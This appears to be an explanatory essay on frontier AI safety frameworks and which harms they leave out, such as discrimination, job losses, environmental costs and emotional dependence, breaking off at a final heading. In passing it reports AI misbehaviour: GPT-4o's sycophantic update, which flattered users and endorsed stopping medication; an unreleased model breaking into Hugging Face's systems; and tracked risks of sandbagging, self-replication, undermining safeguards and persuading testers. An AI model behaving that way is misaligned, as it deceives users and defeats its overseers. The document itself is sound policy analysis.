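# Which harms frontier AI developers' safety frameworks leave out, and whether they should be widened

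## What are frontier safety frameworks, and which harms do they cover?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangers it tests its most capable models for, and what it will do if a model proves dangerous. "Frontier" models are those at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. Developers write these documents themselves and give them different names. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework; Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy; and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Most cover the same few dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape human control.

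Besides safety frameworks, developers publish usage policies, which are rules on what customers may do with their products, and train models to refuse certain requests. A framework differs from these because the developer names a level of ability in advance and commits to particular protections once a model reaches it. A harm outside the framework may still fall under another policy, but the developer has not made this kind of commitment about it.

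METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. Anthropic put the first one into effect on 19 September of that year, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI followed on 18 December with a trial version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), whose stated purpose was to track, evaluate, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks from increasingly powerful models. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting in South Korea, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, and four more have since joined them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

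### How the if-then logic works

Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), for example, the company first chooses a danger and writes a threat model, an account of how a model's abilities could lead to disaster. The disaster has to amount to "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A danger that also passes OpenAI's other tests becomes a tracked category, a kind of capability that the company commits to measure and prepare for.

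For each tracked category, OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards or a halt. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. It reaches "Critical" when it opens a new route to severe harm for which there is no ready precedent. OpenAI tests its models against these descriptions during development and before release, and tries to draw out everything a model can do so that the tests don't underestimate it.

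OpenAI may not release a model rated High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk, and it must protect the model against theft while developing it. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. If OpenAI has not yet worked out which safeguards would be adequate at that level, it must halt further development.

Under the frameworks, developers act on what a model can do in a test, before anyone has come to harm. OpenAI notes that some of the risks have never materialised. Waiting for evidence of casualties would be too late in a pandemic, which is the kind of case the frameworks' designers had most clearly in mind.

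Not every company follows the full scheme. All twelve frameworks contain some protections for models in use, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine, conditions for halting a release in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are among the four without conditions for halting development.

### One threshold, from test to release

A model crosses OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The help must be "counterfactual", meaning beyond what the same people could have done with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI's concern is that such help would lead to more terrorist attacks with known agents. It prioritizes biological tests and uses them as a proxy for the whole category because biological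 weapons could do more damage than chemical ones.

When OpenAI published this threshold in April 2025, it believed that none of its models was yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology. Three months later, it decided to treat ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out multi-step tasks, as High, and so activated the associated safeguards. It announced the decision in the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (a system card is the report on tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model).

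On 30 October 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. The company could not realistically test it by watching novices build weapons, so it relied on proxy tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists tests of laboratory protocols, troubleshooting in virology and knowledge relevant to biological risk, among others.

The knowledge test, which OpenAI developed with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, can understate a model's knowledge because the model may refuse questions it could answer correctly. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights (the numerical parameters that determine how a model behaves) as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model at the time, and differs only in what it will answer and who may use it. According to the news site Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), Astra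 refused 29.2% of the questions and got 63.3% right, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right, taking the most frequent of 32 answers. The most obvious explanation for the 15-percentage-point difference is that GPT-Rosalind-6 refused fewer questions.

To estimate the knowledge that safety training may conceal, OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer. Scored this way, GPT-Rosalind-6 reached 85.0%, above the indicative threshold of 80% for High. It passed the threshold in three of four evaluations under the same scoring, and OpenAI kept the model in the High class.

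Test scores alone do not determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. The 80% line is only indicative, one of the four evaluations came out below its line, and OpenAI cautions that the tests measure specific abilities and do not fully examine a model's capacity for biological harm. Someone has to judge whether good answers to questions amount to real help for a would-be attacker. Anthropic has had the same difficulty with its threshold for AI that does AI research. In February 2026 it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

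At OpenAI, the judgement involves several groups. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that staff prepare one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews both and recommends approving the release, testing further, or strengthening the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. The framework allows outside experts to advise, but every body with a formal role in the decision belongs to OpenAI.

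OpenAI responded to GPT-Rosalind-6's High rating by restricting the model's release rather than withholding it. Only organisations that OpenAI has approved can use the model, and each applicant must show a legitimate mission in the life sciences, a credible use for the model and control over who gets access. Customers must also have a qualified person review the model's output before it informs experiments or publications. According to OpenAI, the model still refuses requests to make biological weapons.

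The "stop" half of the logic was first seriously tested in 2026, in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for the coming Astra model. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and stopped many Astra workloads until they met stricter security requirements. Workloads that already met the requirements continued. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company took these steps both because of Astra's abilities and because another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

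On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* and described the stronger safeguards with which it would release the model. This is consistent with the wording of the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI also writes that standard. If a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may also adjust its own requirements, provided that it says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

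### What the frameworks track

Two of the major frameworks, including OpenAI's, were changing during 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI itself was vaguer that day, announcing that it "will evolve" the document. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still assesses models in the April 2025 categories, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to the ratings quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, both new models are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that is High in self-improvement.

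As far as OpenAI has described it, the planned rewrite is about how the company protects against dangers already on the list. The August announcement covers monitoring, alignment (getting models to behave as intended) and security across training and release, and mentions no new kind of harm.

Anthropic replaced its whole policy on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0, which introduced published safety roadmaps and reports on the risks of all the models it has released. Anthropic revised the new policy three times by the end of May. Version 3.1 clarified the threshold for AI research and made it clearer that Anthropic can pause development even when the policy does not require it. Version 3.2 strengthened outside review of the risk reports, and version 3.3, in effect from 26 May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Here too, Anthropic mentions no new category of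 harm in its summaries of the changes.

The table gives the contents of seven frameworks as METR recorded them in December 2025, with Anthropic's later changes added. The last column gives the terms each developer uses to define the harm, or contribution to harm, that it considers serious enough to cover.

| Developer and framework | What it tracks | How it marks off grave harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars |
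| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 (3.3 since May 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; autonomous AI research; cyber operations. Versions 3.1 and 3.3 revised the thresholds for AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons | In version 2.2, significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using CBRN weapons |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment | "Severe harm"; for CBRN, help to attackers of low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" |
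| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological risks | A "catastrophic outcome" that the model would uniquely enable someone to bring about |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | Quantitative thresholds and metrics for each of the two risks |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy, including AI research | Four levels from low to critical, according to how far the model helps attackers of different skill |
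| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; automated AI research | Capabilities that could cause "severe public safety risks" |

All seven developers track biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Five also track AI's ability to do AI research, reasoning that AI could improve itself too quickly for people to supervise it. Of the other two, xAI addresses loss of control directly, while Meta lists neither AI research nor loss of control. Only Google DeepMind lists harmful manipulation, the use of a model to distort people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. OpenAI used to track a related category, persuasion, but removed it from its framework in 2025.

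OpenAI keeps a second list of "research categories", dangers that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. The list includes nuclear and radiological threats, as well as a model's ability to work for long periods without direction, to copy itself and acquire resources, to underperform on purpose in tests, and to undermine its safeguards. OpenAI studies these dangers and may add them to its main list later. A developer can therefore take a danger seriously while leaving it off the main list, but none of the harms that concern critics of the frameworks' scope appears on the second list either.

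The last column varies more than the middle one. OpenAI defines its threshold in deaths and dollars, which could in principle measure any harm, whatever its cause. Microsoft and Meta consider how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it, as does Google DeepMind for weapons. These thresholds are designed for cases where someone wants to cause damage but lacks the skill or the means. It is not obvious how they would apply to a harm that arises from ordinary use without an attacker, however large the harm. The categories for AI research and misalignment show that developers can write other types of threshold when they see a reason to.

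### The harms outside the lists

Four kinds of harm are missing from all seven lists as named categories:

- Discrimination: an employer who screens applicants with a language model may turn down equally qualified people because of their sex or ethnic background.
- Job losses: firms may hand work to AI systems that they used to pay people to do.
- Environmental costs: the data centres that train and run models consume electricity and water, and generating the electricity may add to greenhouse-gas emissions.
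- Emotional dependence: some people may rely on a chatbot for company or support to a degree that damages their wellbeing, relationships or judgement.

These four harms have little in common except that each tends to be diffuse. The damage reaches many people slowly or in small amounts, and may be large in total without any single event to prevent. Among the twelve companies in METR's comparison, only Cohere and NVIDIA name any of the four, and both name discrimination. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a longer list for legal purposes, which adds harmful manipulation and loss of control, but OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

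The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large international group of experts, also found that the frameworks cover only some of the risks that AI poses. Developers would not dispute this. In a footnote to its definition of severe harm, OpenAI says it deliberately set a high bar so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with many harms below the bar. That explains the omission of small harms better than the omission of harms that are large in total but slow. OpenAI defines severity by deaths, injuries and dollars, which does not by itself exclude slow harms.

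## How do developers decide which harms to track?

Severity is only one of five tests that OpenAI uses to choose its tracked categories, and a danger has to pass all of them. In the second version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sets them out as follows:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
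- Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm, as OpenAI defines it in deaths, injuries and dollars.
- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody can currently bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of attacker or at that cost. The comparison is with existing tools, for example those of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome has happened, people either feel its severe harms at once or cannot avoid them, because there are no "feasible measures to remediate" them.

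"Measurable" refers to the model's abilities, not the harm itself. A harm whose victims can be counted precisely still fails this criterion unless some test of the model would indicate how likely the harm is. Nuclear weapons pose a grave danger but fall short of the criteria. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats from its main list to its research categories in 2025. It explained that much of the necessary expertise is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting, and that physical obstacles such as obtaining fissile material remain.

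The 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT by a year. A fixed date matters because the available tools keep improving. If OpenAI compared each model with the tools already on the market, including its own previous model, every step might look small and no harm would ever count as net new. A harm can also count as net new without being a new kind of harm. People committed fraud and spread propaganda long before 2021, but either could qualify if AI made it possible at a fraction of the cost.

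A harm passes the last test if it is either immediate or irremediable, so a slow harm fails only if someone can stop or reverse it. A cyberattack that did enormous damage by blacking out a region would pass because people would feel it at once, even if engineers could restore the power within days. OpenAI also separates the outcome from the harms that follow it. For example, a terrorist might release a pathogen in an afternoon, and people would die over the following months. Those deaths count as irremediable if nobody has a workable way to prevent them after the release.

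OpenAI uses judgment in applying the tests, through what it calls a "holistic risk assessment". It draws on its own research and, where it sees fit, on academics, outside experts, industry bodies and the US government. If it finds a real risk of severe harm, it "may decide" to monitor the danger. It does not explain in the framework which tests each rejected danger failed.

### Where the tests came from

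OpenAI says in a footnote that its criteria draw partly on Meta's Frontier AI Framework. Meta (2025) published that framework on 3 February, ten weeks before OpenAI's revision. Meta's framework sets four tests that a risk must satisfy.

| Test | Meta, February 2025 | OpenAI's version, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal pathway, with "one or more simulatable threat scenarios along that pathway" | A causal pathway, with no mention of simulation |
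| Measurable | No separate test | Added by OpenAI |
| Catastrophic (OpenAI: severe) | "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects" | Figures for deaths, injuries and economic damage |
| Net new | Impossible at that scale, for that attacker or at that cost "with existing tools and resources" | The same, with frontier AI excluded from the comparison and 2021 as an example |
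| Instantaneous or irremediable | "immediately felt, or inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate" | Almost the same words |

Meta said it wanted a framework that it could put into practice and that would let it base decisions on evidence. It wanted to focus on the most urgent outcomes instead of "a wide range of theoretical risks". This is a good reason to require a plausible pathway to harm, but a weaker reason to require that the harm be immediate or beyond repair, since a slow harm can be documented as well as a fast one.

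Meta has since replaced the document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The four tests remain, but Meta now acknowledges that some catastrophic harms "may unfold gradually or be partially remediable". It calls these harms serious and leaves them to other safety processes. Meta therefore accepts that a catastrophic harm can fall outside its framework because it unfolds gradually.

The new version adds loss of control to Meta's list. Its cybersecurity category includes fraud on a scale that causes mass casualties or significant financial loss, in which AI chooses the victims, wins their trust over long conversations and moves the money. The losses could be spread across many people, each deceived separately. Meta fits them into the category by describing an attack that criminals carry out using specific AI abilities, which can be tested for. A diffuse harm can therefore meet these criteria,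 at least when someone causes it on purpose.

Other developers share the emphasis on speed and permanence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that the effects of the risks in developers' frameworks could be "instantaneous or potentially irreversible once triggered". It gives this as part of the reason those risks need special governance.

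### Biological weapons pass all five tests

Biological weapons are the clearest case for tracking. The pathway to harm is plausible, and OpenAI divides it into five stages: forming the idea, then acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the agent. It can measure how useful a model is at each stage with questions written by specialists, although someone still has to judge what the scores mean, as the GPT-Rosalind-6 results showed. The potential harm is also severe, with OpenAI estimating that a new agent as dangerous as those in the top class of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could kill millions.

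Whether the danger is net new depends on the attacker. Experts could already make known biological agents in 2021, but a model at the High threshold would help novices make them too, which would be new for "that threat actor."

Biological weapons can pass the last test only as irremediable, because an epidemic isn't instantaneous. Nobody can recall a contagious agent once it is spreading, and OpenAI expects society to have few safeguards against a novel one. OpenAI (2023) noted in its first framework that defences such as vaccines are much weaker against novel threats, or don't exist. The argument is weaker for known agents, for which doctors may have treatments. Chemical weapons, which are in the same tracked category, can pass the test as instantaneous because they harm their victims at once.

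### Why persuasion came off the list

OpenAI tracked persuasion from December 2023 until April 2025. Its concern was largely about cost. Strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, such as a long conversation or a polished podcast, and OpenAI expected models to produce any content up to their own level of skill for almost nothing. It defined four levels of risk:

| Level | How persuasive the model's content is | What OpenAI expected at that level |
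|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Negligible impact, because such articles are already common |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, for example a newspaper opinion piece, or a talk with an ordinary person | Significant help for biased journalism, election campaigns and scams |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Able to make almost anyone act against their natural interest | "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states" |

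Under its rules at the time, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was Medium or lower once safeguards were in place, so a High rating for persuasion would have blocked a release. Its recent models' persuasion ratings had already risen to Medium when the company dropped the category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

OpenAI justified the change by saying that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level" and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It said it would rely instead on its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion fails, but readers can reconstruct its reasoning from its documents.

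Persuasion probably meets the plausibility criterion, since OpenAI itself described the pathways to harm in 2023. It also seems to be net new, because propaganda existed before 2021 but could not be produced at almost no cost. On measurability, OpenAI had been rating its models on persuasion, though the ratings may not have been very informative. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes an anonymous safety researcher from outside the company, who said that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and more amorphous than help with weapons or cyberattacks.

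It is harder to tell whether persuasion fails the severity test. OpenAI's wording suggests that it does, because the sentence that rejects persuasion also limits the framework to "a specific definition of severe harms". A stolen election alone doesn't meet that definition, so the harm OpenAI had feared at the High level counts only if it leads to violence or economic collapse. But it is hard to see how the Critical level's weapon for controlling nation-states could fail the test, which requires only one plausible threat model that ends in severe harm. A government acting under hostile influence could start a war.

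Persuasion most clearly fails the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Opinions usually change over weeks or months, which gives opponents time to reply, journalists time to expose a campaign, and voters time to change their minds before the next election. This seems a fair description of the persuasion OpenAI's models were capable of in 2025.

But failing this one test would not explain why persuasion is also missing from the second list, OpenAI's research categories. That list is for dangers that don't meet the criteria, such as nuclear weapons, so a danger that is severe but slow and repairable should also qualify for it. Either OpenAI had decided that persuasion could not contribute to severe harm, which is hard to reconcile with its description of the Critical level, or it used its discretion to leave persuasion out.

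OpenAI kept some parts of the old persuasion category. In 2023 that category included tests of deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving access or information). Both now appear within the research categories, where OpenAI treats them as ways for a model to carry out an attack or get around its safeguards. The main danger that the framework dropped entirely was mass influence on what people believe. OpenAI has since covered manipulation again in its Frontier Governance Framework, the legal document of 2026.

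Opinions on the removal were divided. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other policy institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision "ignores context", because persuasion may be far more dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, the founder of TrueMedia, which offers tools against AI-manipulated content, called the downgrade a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on them. The Medium ratings partly support her concern, although the models were still one level below the rating that would have stopped a release.

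The anonymous researcher thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through OpenAI's terms of service. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary that criticizes many of the new framework's safeguards, still says that dropping persuasion "seems right to me". The author remains somewhat worried about models that manipulate or deceive, but less worried about models that change people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus. On this view, OpenAI kept roughly the right part of the category, though only for research.

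### When a harm prevents its own repair

A sensible argument for the "instantaneous or irremediable" test is that if people can notice a harm after it begins and put it right, a developer can release the model, watch how people use it and correct course. Holding a model back delays its benefits for everyone, and the precautions take computing power and time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its stricter requirements slow down its releases. It therefore makes sense to reserve such measures for damage that nobody could repair later.

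Persuasion might stop people from repairing the harm it causes. Somebody has to recognise that something has gone wrong and want to reverse it, and a sufficiently persuasive model could convince those people that nothing is wrong. It might even convince the staff who test it that it isn't especially persuasive. The damage would appear to fail OpenAI's test because it would build up slowly and be repairable in theory, even though nobody would be trying to repair it.

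OpenAI could accept this objection without giving up the test. The test is whether there are "feasible" ways to remedy the harm, and a remedy that nobody is willing to attempt is arguably not feasible. Persuasion would then fail the test at the Medium level and pass it at the Critical level. The remaining dispute is over how persuasive models can become, and the evidence on this was unsettled in 2025. Shyam Krishna, a researcher at RAND Europe, told Goldman and Kahn that AI's persuasive capabilities in politics were "still a contested issue". But a framework is supposed to prepare a developer for abilities its models don't yet have. The modest abilities of the 2025 models were a reason not to restrict them, but a much weaker reason to stop testing their successors.

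### AI self-improvement and the even application of the tests

OpenAI applied its criteria more leniently to AI self-improvement, which it made a tracked category in the same revision that removed persuasion. It justified this by calling self-improvement a "plausible, net new, and potentially irremediable risk", although the word "potentially" is not in the criterion. It also described the danger as a "hard-to-track" acceleration in AI capabilities with "hard-to-predict" consequences, which fits poorly with the requirements that a tracked risk be measurable and have an identifiable pathway to severe harm.

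The thresholds are more concrete. A model is High in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. One sign of the Critical level is that OpenAI could improve its models by a full generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI can at least try to measure both. But reaching either threshold does not itself harm anyone. The fear is that AI would then develop too fast for people to find and control new risks, and that one of those risks would lead to severe harm.

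Persuasion would probably pass too if OpenAI asked only whether its harms are potentially irremediable. OpenAI could reasonably treat persuasion and AI research differently. AI research speeds up inside a company, where voters, courts and newspapers cannot easily correct it, and a developer that loses control of its models may lose its other safeguards as well. Political persuasion happens among people outside the company, many of whom can respond. OpenAI's appeal to societal solutions suggests that it was thinking of something like this distinction, but none of its five tests covers whether anyone else could deal with the problem.

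Meta makes a similar allowance for loss of control. It tracks the failure of the means by which people evaluate and oversee AI systems, without trying to list the disasters that might result. Meta says it assumes that catastrophic harm "would eventually materialize", so the harm is not immediate, and Meta does not fully explain how it would come about. Both companies therefore relax their criteria for dangers to human control over AI. They may be right to do so, given what is at stake, but it means a developer can choose to track a harm that fails one of its criteria.

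### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) of 17 April, keeps it. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially" change what people believe and do as they interact with it in certain high-stakes contexts, and if this results in additional expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

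A model that is slightly persuasive on every subject would not meet this demanding definition. Google also classes manipulation as a misuse risk, in which a hostile person or group uses the model to cause harm. The threshold is therefore a poor fit for a chatbot that distorts its users' judgement without anyone intending it to.

Google looks for areas where serious risks seem most likely to arise, traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, and sets each threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need. It has no equivalent of the five tests and does not require the harm to be immediate or beyond repair.

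The company measures manipulation by running experiments on people. A representative told Axios about a new suite of evaluations with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025), and Google DeepMind (2026) described the method in March. Researchers record each participant's attitude to a subject, then randomly assign participants to one of three groups: no AI, a model under explicit steering, or a model under non-explicit steering. Afterwards they measure attitudes again, look for changes in behaviour, and debrief the participants. They assess both efficacy (how well the model manipulates people) and propensity (how much it tends to do so).

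Changing attitudes in an experiment is far from causing severe harm. Participants know they are in a study, and a real campaign might go on for months. But tests for biological weapons have a comparable gap between answering questions well and helping someone build a weapon. The difficulty of measuring persuasion may justify a provisional threshold like Google's. Google labels the threshold "exploratory", describes the research as nascent and says its assessment may change substantially.

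The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework added a lower tier of thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the company released this version without its usual press release. Google set the new thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for misalignment. It did not set one for manipulation or otherwise extend its work on that harm, although it may add more thresholds later.

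If a model reaches the manipulation threshold, Google has to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and get internal approval before releasing the model outside the company. Google also recommends protecting the model against theft at the same level as a model that has reached its threshold for biological weapons. It considered going further but decided against it because harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and society has workable defences against it. Much the same facts count against tracking persuasion under OpenAI's last test, whereas Google treats them as a reason to limit the safeguards and still requires the model to pass a review before release.

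## How do developers handle the harms they leave out?

Developers handle the omitted harms outside their frameworks, through rules for customers, instructions for models, research, and safety tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, covers catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic adds that these are "not the only risks we consider important" and that it addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. It keeps the policy narrow to focus on the measures it considers most central.

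### The policies outside the frameworks

Usage policies bind customers. OpenAI's, for example, forbids them to automate high-stakes decisions about employment, housing or credit without human review. An employer who lets ChatGPT reject applicants unsupervised is breaking the rules, and OpenAI can close the account. But OpenAI would have to find out first, and even when an employer follows the rule, the human reviewer may simply approve a biased ranking. The policy doesn't prevent job losses, because a firm that replaces its staff with a model is using the product as intended. Rules for customers also can't limit the electricity that a developer uses to train its own models.

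Developers train their models to follow documents on intended behaviour, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. Both companies tell their models not to flatter people, and both discourage unhealthy reliance. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains the model on a large and varied set of examples of the Model Spec's principles in real situations, including how to respond to signs of a mental health problem. The rules are stricter for users who are under 18, or whom OpenAI predicts to be. The model must not play romantic roles with them or present itself as a substitute for real relationships.

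These documents also prioritize some harms over others. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 has a short list of "hard constraints", which are things Claude must never do, whatever the argument for them. Most concern catastrophe, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure, although the list also includes sexual material involving children. Claude is supposed to weigh a user's long-term wellbeing case by case instead, against other considerations. That approach is sensible for something as variable as wellbeing, but it makes it hard to say when the model has failed.

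Developers respond to job losses mainly with research on societal impacts. Since February 2025, Anthropic has published an Economic Index, which tracks the kinds of work people use Claude for. Research like this can show that a harm is growing, and few outsiders have the data to do it. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not require the company to act on the results, even if the index showed firms replacing their junior staff with Claude.

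### What the system cards report

System cards also contain some test results on harms outside the framework. Much of OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, concerns cybersecurity, biology and the risk that the model acts against its instructions, but the card also has sections on users' wellbeing.

OpenAI's general safety tests use difficult conversations based on real ones and measure how often the model's answers comply with OpenAI's policies. For mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, OpenAI simulates users who hold long conversations with the model and try to draw out bad answers. Every answer counts toward the result, because some problems appear only after many exchanges. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three subjects and in all six tests of how it treats teenagers, a kind of test OpenAI had introduced a month earlier. OpenAI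 chose cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

The card gives full figures on a related subject, the quality of health advice. Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a public test of answers to clinicians, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's Astra card has no section on bias, although the company's cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 both had one. Those sections reported a "first-person fairness" test, which checks whether a model's answers change in stereotyped ways depending on the user's name. OpenAI does not explain the omission in the Astra card, so readers cannot tell whether it skipped the test or ran it and left out an unremarkable result.

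The card does not discuss employment either, although OpenAI measured how well Astra does the work of some of its own staff. It gave the model 41 real bugs from internal research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, and Astra scored 78.05%. OpenAI treats this as evidence about AI self-improvement, and the score was below its indicative threshold for High. The result is also relevant to the job prospects of software engineers.

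OpenAI also does not report how much electricity or water it used to train or run Astra. The closest figure it gives is an estimated 200,000 hours of computing, on a standard type of chip, for part of its automated search for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). OpenAI includes this figure to show how thoroughly it tested the safeguards.

Anthropic's system cards also cover harms that its framework leaves out. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists evaluations of user wellbeing in its abstract, alongside those of honesty and safeguards against misuse. In several cards, Anthropic has also reported results on BBQ, a public benchmark for social stereotypes. Other researchers can repeat tests on a public benchmark, but not tests that use OpenAI's private conversations.

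### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, a harm outside OpenAI's framework got through all the company's checks. On 25 April, ten days after dropping persuasion from the framework, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Users posted conversations in which it praised absurd business ideas and congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. On 2 May, OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

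The cause was a change in training. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI concluded that the new score had weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting flattery. The update also included other changes, such as fresher data and better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

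OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests went well, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for flattery. The company released the update because of the good results, and later called this the wrong decision. The Model Spec had included an instruction not to be sycophantic since February, so OpenAI had already identified the problem, but it had no release test that measured sycophancy.

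Late on 27 April, OpenAI reduced the flattery by changing the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The quick withdrawal partly supports the developers' case for handling such harms outside their frameworks. Users noticed the problem within days, and OpenAI could reverse the update, as the "instantaneous or irremediable" test would suggest. But users noticed because the flattery was crude. A slightly too agreeable model might have stayed in use for months, especially if people rated it highly. Restoring the old model also did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

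Keeping persuasion in the framework would probably not have helped with GPT-4o's problem, which was that users could convince the model too easily. OpenAI's levels for that category described how persuasive a model's content was.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

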